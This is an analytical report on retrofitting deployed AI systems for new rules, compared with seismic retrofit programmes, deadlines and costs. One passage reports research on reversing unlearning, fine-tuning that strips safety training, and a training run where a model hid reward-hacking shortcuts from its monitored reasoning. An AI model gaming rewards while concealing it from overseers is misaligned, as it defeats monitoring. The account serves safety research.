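Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen examples. Unlearning is further training intended to make a model lose particular knowledge, and model editing changes selected parameters directly. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) propose automating such repairs. A program called the Inspector would diagnose a breach of the rules, and another, called the Mechanic, would repair it. The Inspector would then recheck the system, and the cycle would repeat until the system passed.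 Marino and Lane warn that a wrong diagnosis could lead to an unnecessary repair that puts a compliant system in breach. They report no measurements, so the proposal is a research plan and not something the benefits office could buy.

These methods offer weaker guarantees than a permission does. A vendor can show that a retrained model did better on a set of tests, but the model may have become worse at something the tests left out. Under the CACE principle ("changing anything changes everything"), the vendor has to repeat all the old tests as well as run the new one. The record of failure-free use also starts over with the retrained model.

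Knowledge removed by unlearning can also come back. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts they had supposedly lost, then tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first group. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the information must still have been there. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that 16 steps of further training could undo leading unlearning methods. Unlearning may still be useful when a provider keeps the model on its own servers and controls who can train it. It offers much less protection for a model that people can download, because nobody can update the copies they already have.

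Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety training by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, made it answer nearly any harmful request. Harmless, widely used training sets also made models less safe, though to a smaller degree. These models are old, and the exact figures may not apply to current ones. Still, if the office paid a contractor to fine-tune a language model on its past letters, it should repeat the safety tests afterwards, even if every letter was harmless.

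Google reported an example of a training change that concealed a problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (getting a high score without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

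If shortcuts increased as much as the signs of them did, there were 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the original 100 were missing from the reasoning, compared with 46 of the 126. Someone who read only the reasoning would have counted 89 shortcuts at the start and 80 at the end, and might have concluded that the training was helping a little.

This was one small run, and no Google product uses the resulting model. But in a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty was probably responsible. Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and this case is a good argument for that policy. The same caution applies to any retrofit. If the benefits office used its officials' corrections to train the agent, corrections might fall because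 the drafts had improved, or because the agent had learned to write drafts that officials do not question.

### Replacing one part

If the vendor has closed or will not help, the office can replace the part. This is easiest when the part has a fixed interface, meaning an agreed format for its inputs and outputs. A new document reader that accepts the same scans and returns the same fields can replace the old one without changes to the scoring model or the agent. The office can also require the new vendor to provide evidence that the old one never supplied, such as test results on photographed payslips, and a connection for the office's own outside checks.

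A new component can use the same interface as the old one but produce results that mean something different. The old reader might enter a zero when it cannot find an amount, while the new one leaves the field blank. A script written in 2022 may treat the blank as an error and drop the application. The same problem can affect scores. Suppose the office investigates everyone who scores above 70, and the old scoring model puts 4% of applicants above that threshold while a new one puts 9% there. Even if the new model ranks people more accurately, investigations would rise from 12 a day to 27 unless the office adjusted the threshold. The fraud team, which receives a copy of the scores each night, would see an apparent surge in fraud.

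The safest way to find such problems is to run the old and new parts side by side, and use only the old part's results until the comparison is finished. The pipeline would process 6,000 applications over 20 working days. If the two readers led to different decisions in 2% of them, staff would have 120 cases to check. If the new reader was right in 75 of those and the old one in 45, the new reader would be better overall, but it would have given 45 people a wrong decision that the old one would have got right. Before switching, the office should find out whether those 45 people have something in common.

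Running the old and new parts side by side roughly doubles the computing that component needs. Afterwards, the office can move a small share of applications to the new part first and keep the old one ready for a few weeks in case it has to switch back. It should then delete the old part completely to avoid a failure like Knight Capital's.

### Withdrawing a system

Switching a component off is the only one of these changes that guarantees it will do no further harm. An owner might need to do this if the component is too dangerous or would cost more to make safe than it is worth.

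Providers of large models can withdraw a service quickly. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says it could already take its customer-facing models offline before it built the Control Room for research. But a sudden withdrawal causes a fault in the customer's system. The benefits office should know in advance what its agent will do when the language model stops responding, because an agent that treats a missing summary as an empty file might draft a refusal.

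Stopping is also not always safe. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a failed train, which should stop. OpenAI's research jobs are similar, since a stopped job harms nobody outside the company. But if the benefits pipeline stops, people may be unable to pay their rent. A safer arrangement would keep paying current recipients the last approved amount and send new applications to caseworkers, most urgent first. Some people would be overpaid for a while, but the office could correct this later.

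Withdrawing the pipeline only for self-employed applicants, who make up 1% of the total, would take caseworkers about two hours a day. The office could also practise a full withdrawal for one morning, while problems are still easy to reverse. It would learn how many caseworkers it needs and would probably hear from the fraud team for the first time.

Withdrawing a component does not correct decisions the office has already made. If the office switches off the scoring model because the scores were wrong for people with irregular incomes, it still has to find those people and reconsider their cases. It can do that only if it kept the scores, the extracted figures and the version of each component that produced them.

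## Deadlines, extensions and the order of work

The benefits office could restrict its agent's permissions this week, but replacing the document reader would take months, and the same few people would have to do both. Los Angeles had this problem on a larger scale in 1981, when it required the owners of about 8,000 unreinforced masonry buildings to strengthen them. The owners could not all hire engineers and builders in the same year. A retrofit law therefore has to set deadlines, decide which owners must go first, and provide for those who can't finish in time.

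### Sorting buildings by risk

Los Angeles based its deadlines on what a building was for and how many people it held. The full retrofit was due three years after the city served notice on the owner. But as Paxton and colleagues explain, most owners could get more time by first doing part of the work, such as bracing the parapets and tying the walls to the floors and roof.

| Class | Buildings | Full retrofit due | Due if the owner did partial work first |
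|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | Medical and emergency services | 3 years | 3 years |
| High risk | More than 100 occupants | 3 years | 3 years 3 months |
| Medium risk | All others | 3 years | 4 to 6 years |
| Low risk | Fewer than 20 occupants | 3 years | 7 years |

Medical and emergency buildings got no extra time, presumably because a city needs them most just after an earthquake. Crowded buildings got three months, since one collapse could kill many people. The owner of a small building could delay most of the expense for four years by paying for wall ties, which cost much less.

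This offer was not always good for the occupants. Suppose that the owner of a small building finishes the partial work after one year and the rest after seven, and that the partial work removes half the risk. Ignoring any risk that remains after a full retrofit, the occupants' total exposure, measured in years spent in an unstrengthened building, is:

1 + 6 × 0.5 = 4

If the owner had met the three-year deadline, their exposure would have been 3. To do as well, the partial work would have to remove at least two-thirds of the risk. But an owner who couldn't raise the money in three years might have finished in five or six, and the occupants are better off with partial work than with that delay. Partial work is therefore worthwhile when it removes most of the danger or when the full deadline is unrealistic.

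San Francisco's 1992 ordinance also took account of the ground, because soft soil tends to shake harder than rock.

| Level | Buildings | Apply for a permit within | Finish within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gathering places for 300 or more people, schools, and buildings of four or more storeys on poor soil | 2 years | 3.5 years |
| 2 | Other buildings on poor soil in dense districts | 2.5 years | 5 years |
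| 3 | Other buildings on poor soil elsewhere | 8 years | 11 years |
| 4 | All others | 10 years | 13 years |

Levels 2 and 3 have the same soil, but falling walls are more likely to hit someone in a dense district. The separate date for permits let the city see which owners were falling behind while there was still time to press them. By 2006, around the time of the last deadlines, owners had retrofitted or demolished 86% of the buildings.

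### Longer deadlines in Los Angeles since 2015

In 2015 Los Angeles passed ordinances for two more types of building. A soft-story building is a wooden apartment block with a weak ground floor, often because much of it is open parking. A non-ductile concrete building lacks the steel reinforcement that would let its frame bend without breaking. *Summary of Relevant Progress at the Local Level* (Saiyed, 2025), a review for the city of Palo Alto, gives the time limits as seven years for soft-story buildings and 25 years for concrete ones. Concrete retrofits are much harder to pay for, and some cost $15 million.

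The Los Angeles Department of Building and Safety (LADBS) sent the first soft-story orders to owners of large apartment buildings, according to its *Soft Story Retrofit Program*. The table shows the status of the soft-story and non-ductile concrete programs in February 2024, based on LADBS's *Soft Story Retrofit Program Status* (2024) and *Non-Ductile Concrete Retrofit Program Status* (2024).

| Buildings | Step | Due after notice | Completed |
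|---|---|---|---|
| 12,347 soft-story | Submit plans | 2 years | 95% |
| | Get permits | 3.5 years | 89% |
| | Finish the work | 7 years | 76% |
| 1,194 concrete | Submit a checklist | 3 years | 62% |
| | Submit plans | 10 years | 12% |
| | Finish the work | 25 years | 6% |

These figures are the last in the series, and they are unreliable. The Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles’ building earthquake retrofit data have been outdated for years* (2024) found that the city had wrongly recorded which buildings had been retrofitted. The city stopped its monthly reports that February. Its corrected count in July was 101 concrete buildings with finished retrofits, or about 8%. Saiyed's review, revised in November 2025, still relied on the February 2024 figures for soft-story buildings.

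Work under the concrete programme is not due until the 2040s, so the fact that only 8% of owners have finished does not mean the programme has failed. The record on the checklist is more worrying, because it required no construction and the earliest ones were due around 2020, yet more than a third of owners had still not complied in 2024. The distant final deadline may have made the early steps seem less urgent too.

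The 25-year limit also fits badly with the city's other rules. Saiyed reports that a building permit lasts six months to a year, while owners have 15 years between submitting their plans and finishing the work. Some owners confused the "plan" they had to submit with "construction documents". San Francisco's soft-story programme, with staggered deadlines of up to seven years, had reached 94% of nearly 5,000 buildings by 2025. Seven years seems to be enough for a fairly simple retrofit if the city follows up.

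### California's hospital deadlines

California has changed the deadlines for its hospitals many times. An earthquake in 1971 destroyed the veterans' hospital and led to a law requiring new hospitals to be able to keep operating after an earthquake. After the 1994 Northridge earthquake, legislators passed a second law, for existing hospitals. It required every hospital building to be strong enough to stay standing by 2008. By 2030, hospitals must also be able to keep working, so their pipes, ceilings and equipment have to survive, and they need a 72-hour emergency water supply.

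A hospital can meet the 2008 standard and still be unusable in an emergency. In KFF Health News' *California Hospitals Scramble on Earthquake Retrofits as State Limits Extensions*, the engineer Jonathan Stewart points out that the 2023 earthquake in Turkey left a number of hospitals intact but unusable.

The Department of Health Care Access and Information (HCAI), which supervises hospital construction, lists more than a dozen acts since 2000 that changed the law in its *Changes to Seismic Safety Law*. The table shows the main extensions of the 2008 deadline.

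| Extension | Hospitals that could get more time | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Early extensions | Those whose area would otherwise lose care it needed | 2013 |
| SB 1661 (2006) | Those already building but delayed by things outside their control | 2015 |
| SB 306 (2007) | City and county hospitals, and others in serious financial hardship, that agreed to replace their buildings | 2020 |
| SB 90 (2011) | Those that qualified on the strength of the building, the local need for their services and their finances | Up to 2020 |
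| AB 2190 (2018) | Those that still had a 2020 deadline and met certain conditions | July 2022 for a retrofit or replacement, January 2025 for a rebuild |

In late 2024, about 20 of California's 410 hospitals still had at least one building that did not meet the original 2008 standard. Roughly 95% of hospitals had therefore complied, but some took more than a decade longer than legislators had intended.

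Many more hospitals have yet to meet the 2030 standard. A little over five years before the deadline, KFF Health News found that 251 hospitals, or 61%, had buildings that did not meet it, 674 buildings in all. Some hospitals will finish on time, so the share that misses the deadline should be smaller. The California Hospital Association told the governor that many hospitals would miss it and that state law would force them to close.

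In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have let every hospital apply for up to five more years. He signed a narrower one, AB 869, for small, rural and financially distressed hospitals, among others. HCAI's *Seismic Compliance Plan, and AB 869 Delays Beyond 2030 Deadline* (2025) sets out how the delay works:

- A hospital can get up to three more years, until January 2033. If something outside its control then holds up the work, it can ask for up to two more, until January 2035, but HCAI will not consider such requests before 2030.
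- The hospital had to submit a plan by 1 January 2026 that gives a schedule for each building and ten critical milestones for the whole site, such as getting a permit or starting construction.
- If it misses a critical milestone, it must pay $5,000 a day until it catches up. It also cannot get building permits for anything except earthquake work, maintenance and emergency repairs.

HCAI's updated timeline, published in August 2026, still gave 1 January 2030 as the general deadline. By then, the period for requesting an AB 869 delay had closed. Hospitals without a delay must get permits by March 2028 for work on their pipes, equipment and other non-structural parts. The industry is still asking for more time, and the California Hospital Association's *About 2030 Seismic Requirements* again warns of closures.

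### Whether extensions reward delay

Nurses' unions say that the hospitals have had three decades and that most of them can afford the work. The record partly supports them. A hospital that borrowed heavily to meet the 2008 deadline got nothing for being early, while one that waited could keep its money for another 12 years or more. After five extensions, a hospital manager could reasonably expect a sixth.

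In 2022 Newsom vetoed a bill to give more time to a single hospital, Alameda Hospital, on an island in San Francisco Bay. Its operator and the local health care district then used money from a property tax to back a loan, and they expect to finish the $25 million retrofit in 2027, three years early. The hospital's managers would probably have moved more slowly with the extension, though this is only one case and the hospital had a local tax to draw on.

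The hospitals' best argument is that closing them would also lead to deaths. A closed hospital harms patients every day, while the earthquake may not come for decades. This harm also made the original deadlines hard to enforce. Few governors would shut the only emergency room in a rural county over inadequate ceiling braces, and hospital managers know it. A $5,000 daily fine is a much weaker threat than closure, but the state is more likely to impose it.

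The fine, about $1.8 million a year, also seems large enough to influence a small hospital. If a hospital borrows at 5%, postponing a $25 million retrofit by a year saves $1.25 million in interest, less than the fine. Postponing a $92 million retrofit, the average cost per building in a 2019 study, saves $4.6 million, so a large hospital might prefer to pay the fine. Rising construction prices would reduce these savings, and the freeze on other building permits would give hospitals another reason not to wait.

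Some deadlines become impossible to meet for reasons outside the owner's control. Santa Monica added two years to all its retrofit deadlines during the COVID-19 pandemic. San José postponed the start of its soft-story ordinance to April 2026, largely because California had lost a $33 million federal grant meant to help owners pay. Extending every deadline made sense in Santa Monica because the pandemic affected everyone, but it makes less sense for California's hospitals, whose profit margins in early 2024 ranged from −5% in the weakest quarter of hospitals to +13% in the strongest. Extensions that depend on need and progress are better for them, as Newsom argued in his veto message.

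A government can also reward owners who act early. *California Retrofit Ordinances for Concrete Buildings* (2025), a briefing by the engineering firm SGH, explains that owners who meet San Francisco's voluntary standard for concrete buildings are exempt from any future mandatory ordinance for 20 years. An owner can therefore start now without worrying that the city will demand something different in five years.

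### Postponed AI rules in the EU and Colorado

The EU had better reasons than California for changing its deadlines, but it asked for less in return. It postponed its high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. The EU argued in the preamble to the amending regulation that keeping the old dates would have raised costs too much.

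Providers were not to blame for either delay. A company can try to meet a requirement for "appropriate" accuracy without a standard, but it may have to redo the work when the standard is published. But the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, only six days before the rules for listed uses were due to start. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to, and those that had waited in the hope of a postponement got one, so more companies may wait the next time standards run late.

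The European Commission had originally proposed starting the rules for listed uses six months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and the rules for products 12 months after. The dates that are now law would have been the latest possible start. This would have tied the deadline to the cause of the delay, but companies could not have planned around a date that depended on someone else's progress. With fixed dates, the EU will face the same choice in 2027 if the standards are late again. To prevent this, the regulation says that the Commission should have the supporting measures ready in time.

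A hospital that wants more time under AB 869 has to submit a schedule and meet milestones. The EU gave every provider of a high-risk system more time without requiring a plan or any interim work. It could have kept the August 2026 date for a few duties that depend less on technical standards, such as keeping logs and naming the people who oversee a system, and postponed the rest. Those duties would have been an early, partial measure, like bracing a building's parapets before the full retrofit. The objection is that countries without a supervising authority could not have enforced even those duties. But the logs would still have been useful later, when providers and users had to show how their older systems behaved.

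Colorado postponed its AI law because legislators could not agree on what it should require. The 2024 act covered AI used in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, and was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. In August 2025 the legislature moved the date to 30 June 2026, giving itself another session to revise the act. This kind of postponement is harder on a careful owner than a late technical standard, because the duties themselves may change. The safest work in the meantime is whatever would be useful under almost any version of the law, such as making an inventory and saving test results.

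### California's dates for existing decision tools

California's privacy agency finalised rules in September 2025 that set separate compliance dates for existing and new tools. They cover businesses that use automated technology to replace, or largely replace, human judgment in significant decisions such as hiring and lending. A business already using such a tool has until 1 January 2027 to tell people about it, explain its decisions on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. A business that adopts one after that date must comply from first use. The extra time for existing tools ends whether or not anyone changes them, unlike the EU's exemption for unchanged private systems.

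The rules give businesses more time for the harder paperwork. Businesses must assess the privacy risks of certain activities, including automated decisions of this kind. The assessment is due by the end of 2027 for ongoing activities that began before 2026, and before the activity begins for new ones. Cybersecurity audit reports are due in April 2028 from businesses with more than $100 million in revenue, in April 2029 from those with $50 million to $100 million, and in 2030 from smaller ones.

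Ordering firms by revenue is convenient because revenue is easy to check and larger firms can usually afford to comply first. But revenue measures danger less directly than San Francisco's risk levels did. A small company that screens tenants for thousands of landlords could do more harm than a large furniture retailer.

### Which system to fix first

An organisation with several unsafe systems and one team to fix them has to choose an order. Starting with the most harmful system can be a mistake if another one is much quicker to fix. In this example, each system keeps causing its monthly loss until the team has fixed it. The losses could be measured in thousands of dollars or in wrong decisions.

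| System | Expected loss per month | Months to fix | Loss divided by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 1 |

If the team goes by monthly loss alone, it fixes A, then C, then B. It finishes A after 6 months, C after 14 and B after 15:

12 × 6 + 8 × 14 + 5 × 15 = 259

If it goes by loss divided by time, the order is B, A, C, and the team finishes after 1, 7 and 15 months:

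5 × 1 + 12 × 7 + 8 × 15 = 209

The work takes 15 months either way, but the total loss is 19% lower. To see why, compare A and B. If the team fixes A first, B has to wait six extra months at 5 a month, which costs 30. If it fixes B first, A has to wait one extra month, which costs 12. In general, a system with monthly loss w₁ and repair time t₁ should go before one with w₂ and t₂ if:

w₁ / t₁ > w₂ / t₂

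Operations researchers call this Smith's rule. It gives the lowest possible total if the team works on one system at a time, the losses are constant, and the jobs can be done in any order. The estimates don't need to be very accurate. B should stay first unless it takes more than two and a half months, and A should stay ahead of C unless A takes more than a year.

San Francisco faced a similar question when it planned its concrete programme, which grouped old concrete frames with tilt-ups. Tilt-ups have concrete wall panels that were cast flat and then lifted into place, and they are usually simpler to retrofit. Saiyed reports a concern that the grouping would delay tilt-up retrofits while the city dealt with the harder buildings, and recommends considering separate timelines.

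Partial work can reduce the loss further. Suppose that the team could spend one month putting limits around system C that would halve its loss, and that the full repair would still take eight months. The limits would save 4 a month for one month's work, so they should come after B and before A. The team would finish B after 1 month, the limits after 2, A after 8 and the rest of C after 16:

5 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 12 × 8 + 4 × 16 = 173

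The whole job now takes a month longer, but the total loss falls from 209 to 173.

A badly chosen deadline can have the opposite effect. If a law required the team to finish C within 12 months, and partial work did not count, the best remaining order would be B, C, A, with a total loss of 257, almost as bad as ordering the work by monthly loss alone. A regulator that sets one date for a whole type of system cannot know every team's workload, so it should allow an owner to propose a different order and show why it is safer. But it should also set a latest date, because otherwise a system that is slow to fix and harms only a few people could stay at the end of the queue indefinitely as new jobs arrive.

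Real systems also depend on one another. The benefits office should not retrain its scoring model on the old document reader's figures if it is about to replace the reader, even if Smith's rule puts retraining first.

As a public authority in the EU, the office would have until 2 August 2030. Suppose buying and installing a new reader takes 12 months and retraining the scoring model takes six. The side-by-side test of the two readers adds a month, and the 100 working days needed to support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 add about five months. That makes 24 months, so the office would have to start by August 2028. If it wants six months in reserve in case the vendor is late or the new reader fails its test, it should start by February 2028.

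## Who pays for the work

The benefits office will have to pay for those two years of work, and it probably did not budget for a retrofit when it bought the scoring model in 2019. Owners of brick buildings in Los Angeles had the same problem after the city passed its 1981 ordinance. The city gave most of them no significant financial help, though it offered low-interest loans for residential and partly residential buildings, which together made up more than 1,500 of the buildings under the ordinance.

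### Public loans

A low-interest loan makes a retrofit easier to afford, but someone still has to repay it. If an owner borrows $200,000, about the average cost of strengthening a brick building in 1990, and divides the repayments among 20 apartments for 15 years, each tenant pays about $107 a month at 10% interest, or about $74 at 4%.

Actual rent increases in Los Angeles were similar. Paxton and colleagues report typical increases of $69 to $144 a month in 1989 dollars, when rents were $400 to $500, so a tenant's rent could rise by 14% to 36%. Many of these tenants had low incomes and already spent an above-average share of their income on rent. Comerio, a researcher who studied the loans, recommended limiting increases to $100 a month or less.

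By 1989, owners had demolished 8% of the residential and mixed-use buildings, and another 9% were in danger of demolition because their owners had not complied. Comerio recommended that the city at least make owners get cost estimates and discuss funding with officials before demolishing a building. This was sensible because an owner who has never priced a retrofit can't know whether a loan would make it affordable.

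Some Los Angeles owners used their loans for unrelated improvements, so Comerio also wanted stricter control of the money. San Francisco had the opposite problem. Voters approved $350 million in bonds for retrofit loans, including $150 million for affordable housing, but by 2014 the city had lent only $60 million because it had restricted who could borrow and what for. Owners had retrofitted 78% of the city's listed brick buildings by 2006 anyway, so most must have found the money elsewhere. A lender could avoid both problems by keeping eligibility rules simple and releasing money only for itemised bills for the required work.

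### Rent rules for soft-story buildings

Cities that required retrofits of soft-story apartment blocks also had to decide how much of the cost owners could add to the rent. The rules below come mainly from Saiyed, with details for San Francisco from SF Apartment (2017), a landlords' magazine.

| City | Share of the cost that tenants may have to pay | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 100%, over 20 years | Rent can rise each year by $30 or 10% of base rent, whichever is greater |
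| Los Angeles | 50%, over 10 years | $38 a month |
| Oakland | 70%, over 25 years | Caps on the increase |
| Berkeley | 100%, over 8 years | Only in buildings of up to 12 apartments |
| West Hollywood | None automatically | Owners can apply for an increase if they would otherwise lose a fair return |

San Francisco and Berkeley make exceptions for tenants in financial hardship. San Francisco's similar rule for brick buildings limits the yearly increase to 10% of a tenant's base rent and lets the landlord carry any excess into later years.

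The Los Angeles Times' *As San Francisco rents soar, tenants still willing to pay* (2015) describes a nine-apartment building in San Francisco with a $99,000 retrofit. The cost per apartment was $11,000, or about $46 a month over 20 years, and interest brought the rent increase to about $62 a month. Under the Los Angeles rule, tenants would owe half the cost over 10 years, which is also about $46 a month before interest, so the cap would limit the increase to $38. Los Angeles could have let owners pass on the full cost, up to $75 a month, but its housing officials proposed an even split.

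It is reasonable to divide the cost between tenants and owners because both benefit. Tenants are less likely to die in an earthquake and more likely to keep a rent-controlled home, since buildings that replaced collapsed ones would not have rent control. Owners protect their property and rental income, and reduce their risk of lawsuits. One San Francisco landlord described the work as "basically asset preservation". A long repayment period is fairer than a short one because it spreads the cost to tenants who move in later, who also benefit.

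But capping rents does not help an owner who can't raise the rest of the money. Saiyed cites 2023 research by Burton and colleagues that found slower retrofit progress in the low-income and majority-Black or Hispanic neighbourhoods of Los Angeles. Financial barriers were part of the reason. Tenants in those areas may have lower rent increases than they would in San Francisco but spend longer in a dangerous building.

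Tenants can also lose their homes during the work. Santa Monica makes owners pay for temporary relocation, and Albany and Mill Valley changed their rules to stop landlords from using a retrofit as grounds for eviction. Los Angeles requires a plan to protect tenants and their belongings during construction. These rules cost owners money, so a city that adopts them without offering financial help may get fewer retrofits.

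### Grants and voluntary work

California offered grants in 2026 to owners of soft-story buildings with five to ten apartments. The California Residential Mitigation Program's *EMR Retrofit Grant Registration* sets the limit at $4,260 per apartment plus $7,000 for engineering and permits, so a ten-apartment building could get:

10 × $4,260 + $7,000 = $49,600

The grant cannot exceed 70% of eligible costs. Owners could register between 19 August and 30 September, but only if their building was in one of 14 cities that require soft-story retrofits and the city had already ordered them to act. Owners who had started the work could still qualify unless they had finished it. As with California's hospital extensions, some owners who acted promptly therefore got less than those who waited. A fairer programme would also repay part of the cost to owners who had recently finished the work and could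 show financial need.

Grants work less well when the retrofit is optional. Berkeley offered to pay up to 40% of the cost for 750 concrete and tilt-up buildings. It received 41 applications, and 11 owners went ahead. Oakland offered to pay 75% and drew about 200 applicants, but its $4.5 million grant covered only 37 of them.

Earlier figures for brick buildings also suggest that incentives have a modest effect. The California Seismic Safety Commission found in 2004 that nine cities with voluntary programmes and financial incentives had an average retrofit rate of 20%, compared with 11% in 32 cities without incentives. Cities that ordered owners to act had far higher rates. The nine cities may have had richer owners or more committed officials, so the incentives may not explain the whole difference.

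Grants can also make the work more expensive. According to Saiyed, construction costs for subsidised buildings in Oakland were more than double those for unsubsidised ones, though some of the subsidised buildings may have needed more work. If a grant alone doubled the price of a $100,000 job and paid 75% of the new price, the public would spend $150,000 to save the owner $50,000. California's fixed limit per apartment reduces this risk because the owner has to pay anything the builder charges above the limit.

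### Hospital costs

Preparing California's hospitals for their 2030 deadline will cost far more than any of these programmes. *Updating the Costs of Compliance for California's Hospital Seismic Safety Standards* (Preston, LaTourrette and colleagues, 2019), a report from the research organisation RAND, estimated the remaining cost at $34 billion to $143 billion. The range is wide because the total depends on how many buildings hospitals replace instead of retrofitting, and on how fast construction prices rise.

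The California Hospital Association, which wants later deadlines, paid for the study, but RAND's earlier estimates were also large. *SB1953 and the Challenge of Hospital Seismic Safety in California* (2006) put the cost at $45 billion to $110 billion, up from $41.7 billion in RAND's 2002 study, and warned that financing could as much as double the total. A replacement hospital also has benefits other than earthquake safety, such as modern operating rooms, so counting its whole price as a seismic cost would be misleading.

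Many hospitals would struggle to pay. The American Hospital Association (2019) reported RAND's finding that one in three California hospitals was already in financial distress, and that the share could pass one half as they complied. The state provides little help. KFF Health News found that a tax on electronic cigarettes provided $2 million to $3 million a year for small and rural hospitals. A one-time state contribution of $50 million was less than the average cost of a single building in RAND's study. Hospitals will probably recover some of the rest from patients and insurers, but RAND was unsure in 2006 who would ultimately pay.

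Preston and colleagues also called for a fuller analysis of the law's benefits. Without one, legislators can't tell whether those benefits justify the $34 billion cost.

### Who could pay for an AI retrofit

The cost of fixing an AI system can fall on the model's developer, the integrator that assembles the parts, the deployer, the deployer's customers, or the public. In the benefits pipeline, the scoring model's vendor could retrain it, but the 2019 contract probably doesn't cover later safety laws, so the vendor will want to charge. The language model's provider can spread the cost of a fix across all its customers or absorb it, as OpenAI says it will do with the cost of its monitoring. The contractor that connected the agent, an integrator, will probably bill for the extra hours.

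Most of these bills go to the office, as the deployer. It can't charge people for applying for benefits, so it has to ask for more public money or cut something else. A bank with the same four parts could raise its fees instead, though competition might stop it from passing on the full amount.

Leaving the pipeline alone also costs money. Suppose it wrongly refuses 75 people a year, or 1 in 1,000 applicants, and each loses $2,000 before the office corrects the mistake. Together they lose $150,000 a year, but the office pays none of it, so an office that considers only its own budget will tend to spend too little on repairs.

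A law can assign the work to whoever can do it most cheaply and still divide the cost. Owners of soft-story buildings in San Francisco have to hire the builder, even though their tenants may eventually repay the full cost. Similarly, a regulator could require a model's developer to fix a fault and let the developer charge deployers part of the cost. This works only if the developer still exists and the regulator can enforce the requirement against it, which is less likely for a model from 2019.

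### Published estimates for the AI Act

Researchers often cite two estimates of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act, and both appear in *Red Teaming AI Policy* and in Marino and Lane. Laurer and colleagues (2021) estimate that compliance could add up to 17% to the cost of an AI system, or about €29,000 for an average system costing €170,000. This assumes that the company does none of the compliance work already, so it is closer to a maximum than an average. Koh and colleagues (2024) estimate that compliance could cost as much as €400,000, but only for some types of system.

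Both figures are predictions, because the high-risk rules don't apply yet. They may also be too low for some old systems, since the owner of a 2019 model may have to reconstruct test records that the developer of a new system can keep during testing.

The European Commission estimated that its proposal to postpone and simplify the Act would save €297 million to €433 million. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) gives this total but no full impact assessment, on the grounds that the changes were technical. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) shows how officials calculated each part.

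| Proposed change | Calculation | Claimed saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules wait until standards are ready | 34% of €200–600 million in compliance and checking costs | €68–204 million |
| Companies no longer have to ensure that staff understand AI | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €223 million |
| Less paperwork for firms just above the small-business limit | 1,250 companies × 25% of €8,000 | €2.5 million |
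| No registration of systems that claim an exemption | 1,485 companies × 2.5 hours × €40 | €0.15 million |
| An EU office supervises some systems instead of national authorities | 62 fewer staff × €60,000 | €3.7 million |

The 34% comes from a survey about how much costs would rise without technical standards. A fifth of respondents expected an increase of more than 80%, 13% expected 50% to 80%, and 27% expected 20% to 50%. The remaining 40% gave no figure. The Commission does not show how it averaged these answers, but the result is 34% if the top group counts as 80%, the middle groups count as 65% and 35%, and everyone without an answer counts as zero:

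0.20 × 80 + 0.133 × 65 + 0.267 × 35 + 0.40 × 0 ≈ 34

Leaving out respondents who gave no figure would raise the average to about 57%. The percentages could have come from just 15 people, so neither average is reliable.

The smaller items have problems too. The Commission starts with 38,000 mid-sized firms and assumes that 41% use AI, that a third of those develop it, and that the Act's requirements affect a tenth of the developers. These assumptions give about 520 firms, not 1,250.

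The biggest problem is that legislators did not adopt all these changes. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final law, still requires companies to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), calls this an "obligation of means", which requires an effort but not a particular result. The Commission had expected between half and three-quarters of its total saving to come from ending the old duty, and the €1,000 per company was its own guess. Providers must still register exempt systems, though with a shorter form. The law also sets fixed dates instead of waiting for standards, so the saving from the postponement depends on the standards being ready in time.

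The Commission accepted that postponement could slightly delay the Act's benefits to society, but it did not estimate the resulting loss. Its figures, like the hospital estimates, are therefore of limited use for deciding whether the rules' benefits justify their costs.

### Why small firms find compliance harder

Some compliance costs are the same however many customers a company has. If a quality management system costs $200,000, a firm with 10 customers has to recover $20,000 from each, while a firm with 1,000 customers needs only $200. The larger firm may also already have lawyers and be able to borrow more cheaply. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) notes that small firms and individual developers often lack the expertise to interpret the law. Some now use software that asks about their system and identifies their legal duties, but their answers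 can't show whether the system works safely.

The EU's data protection law provides some evidence of this effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies that found a 2.1% fall in technology firms' profits and a 26% fall in the data firms stored. The fall in stored data raised total production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%. According to the review, the more reliable finding is that the costs fell on small firms, while large ones benefited from the resulting concentration. The review recommends reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies.

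The AI Act gives small firms practical help instead of money. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) describes guidance, standard templates, and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test systems under official supervision. The original Act let firms with fewer than ten employees use a simpler quality management system. The 2026 changes extended this option to all small and medium-sized companies, and the Commission estimated that about 7,000 more companies would benefit.

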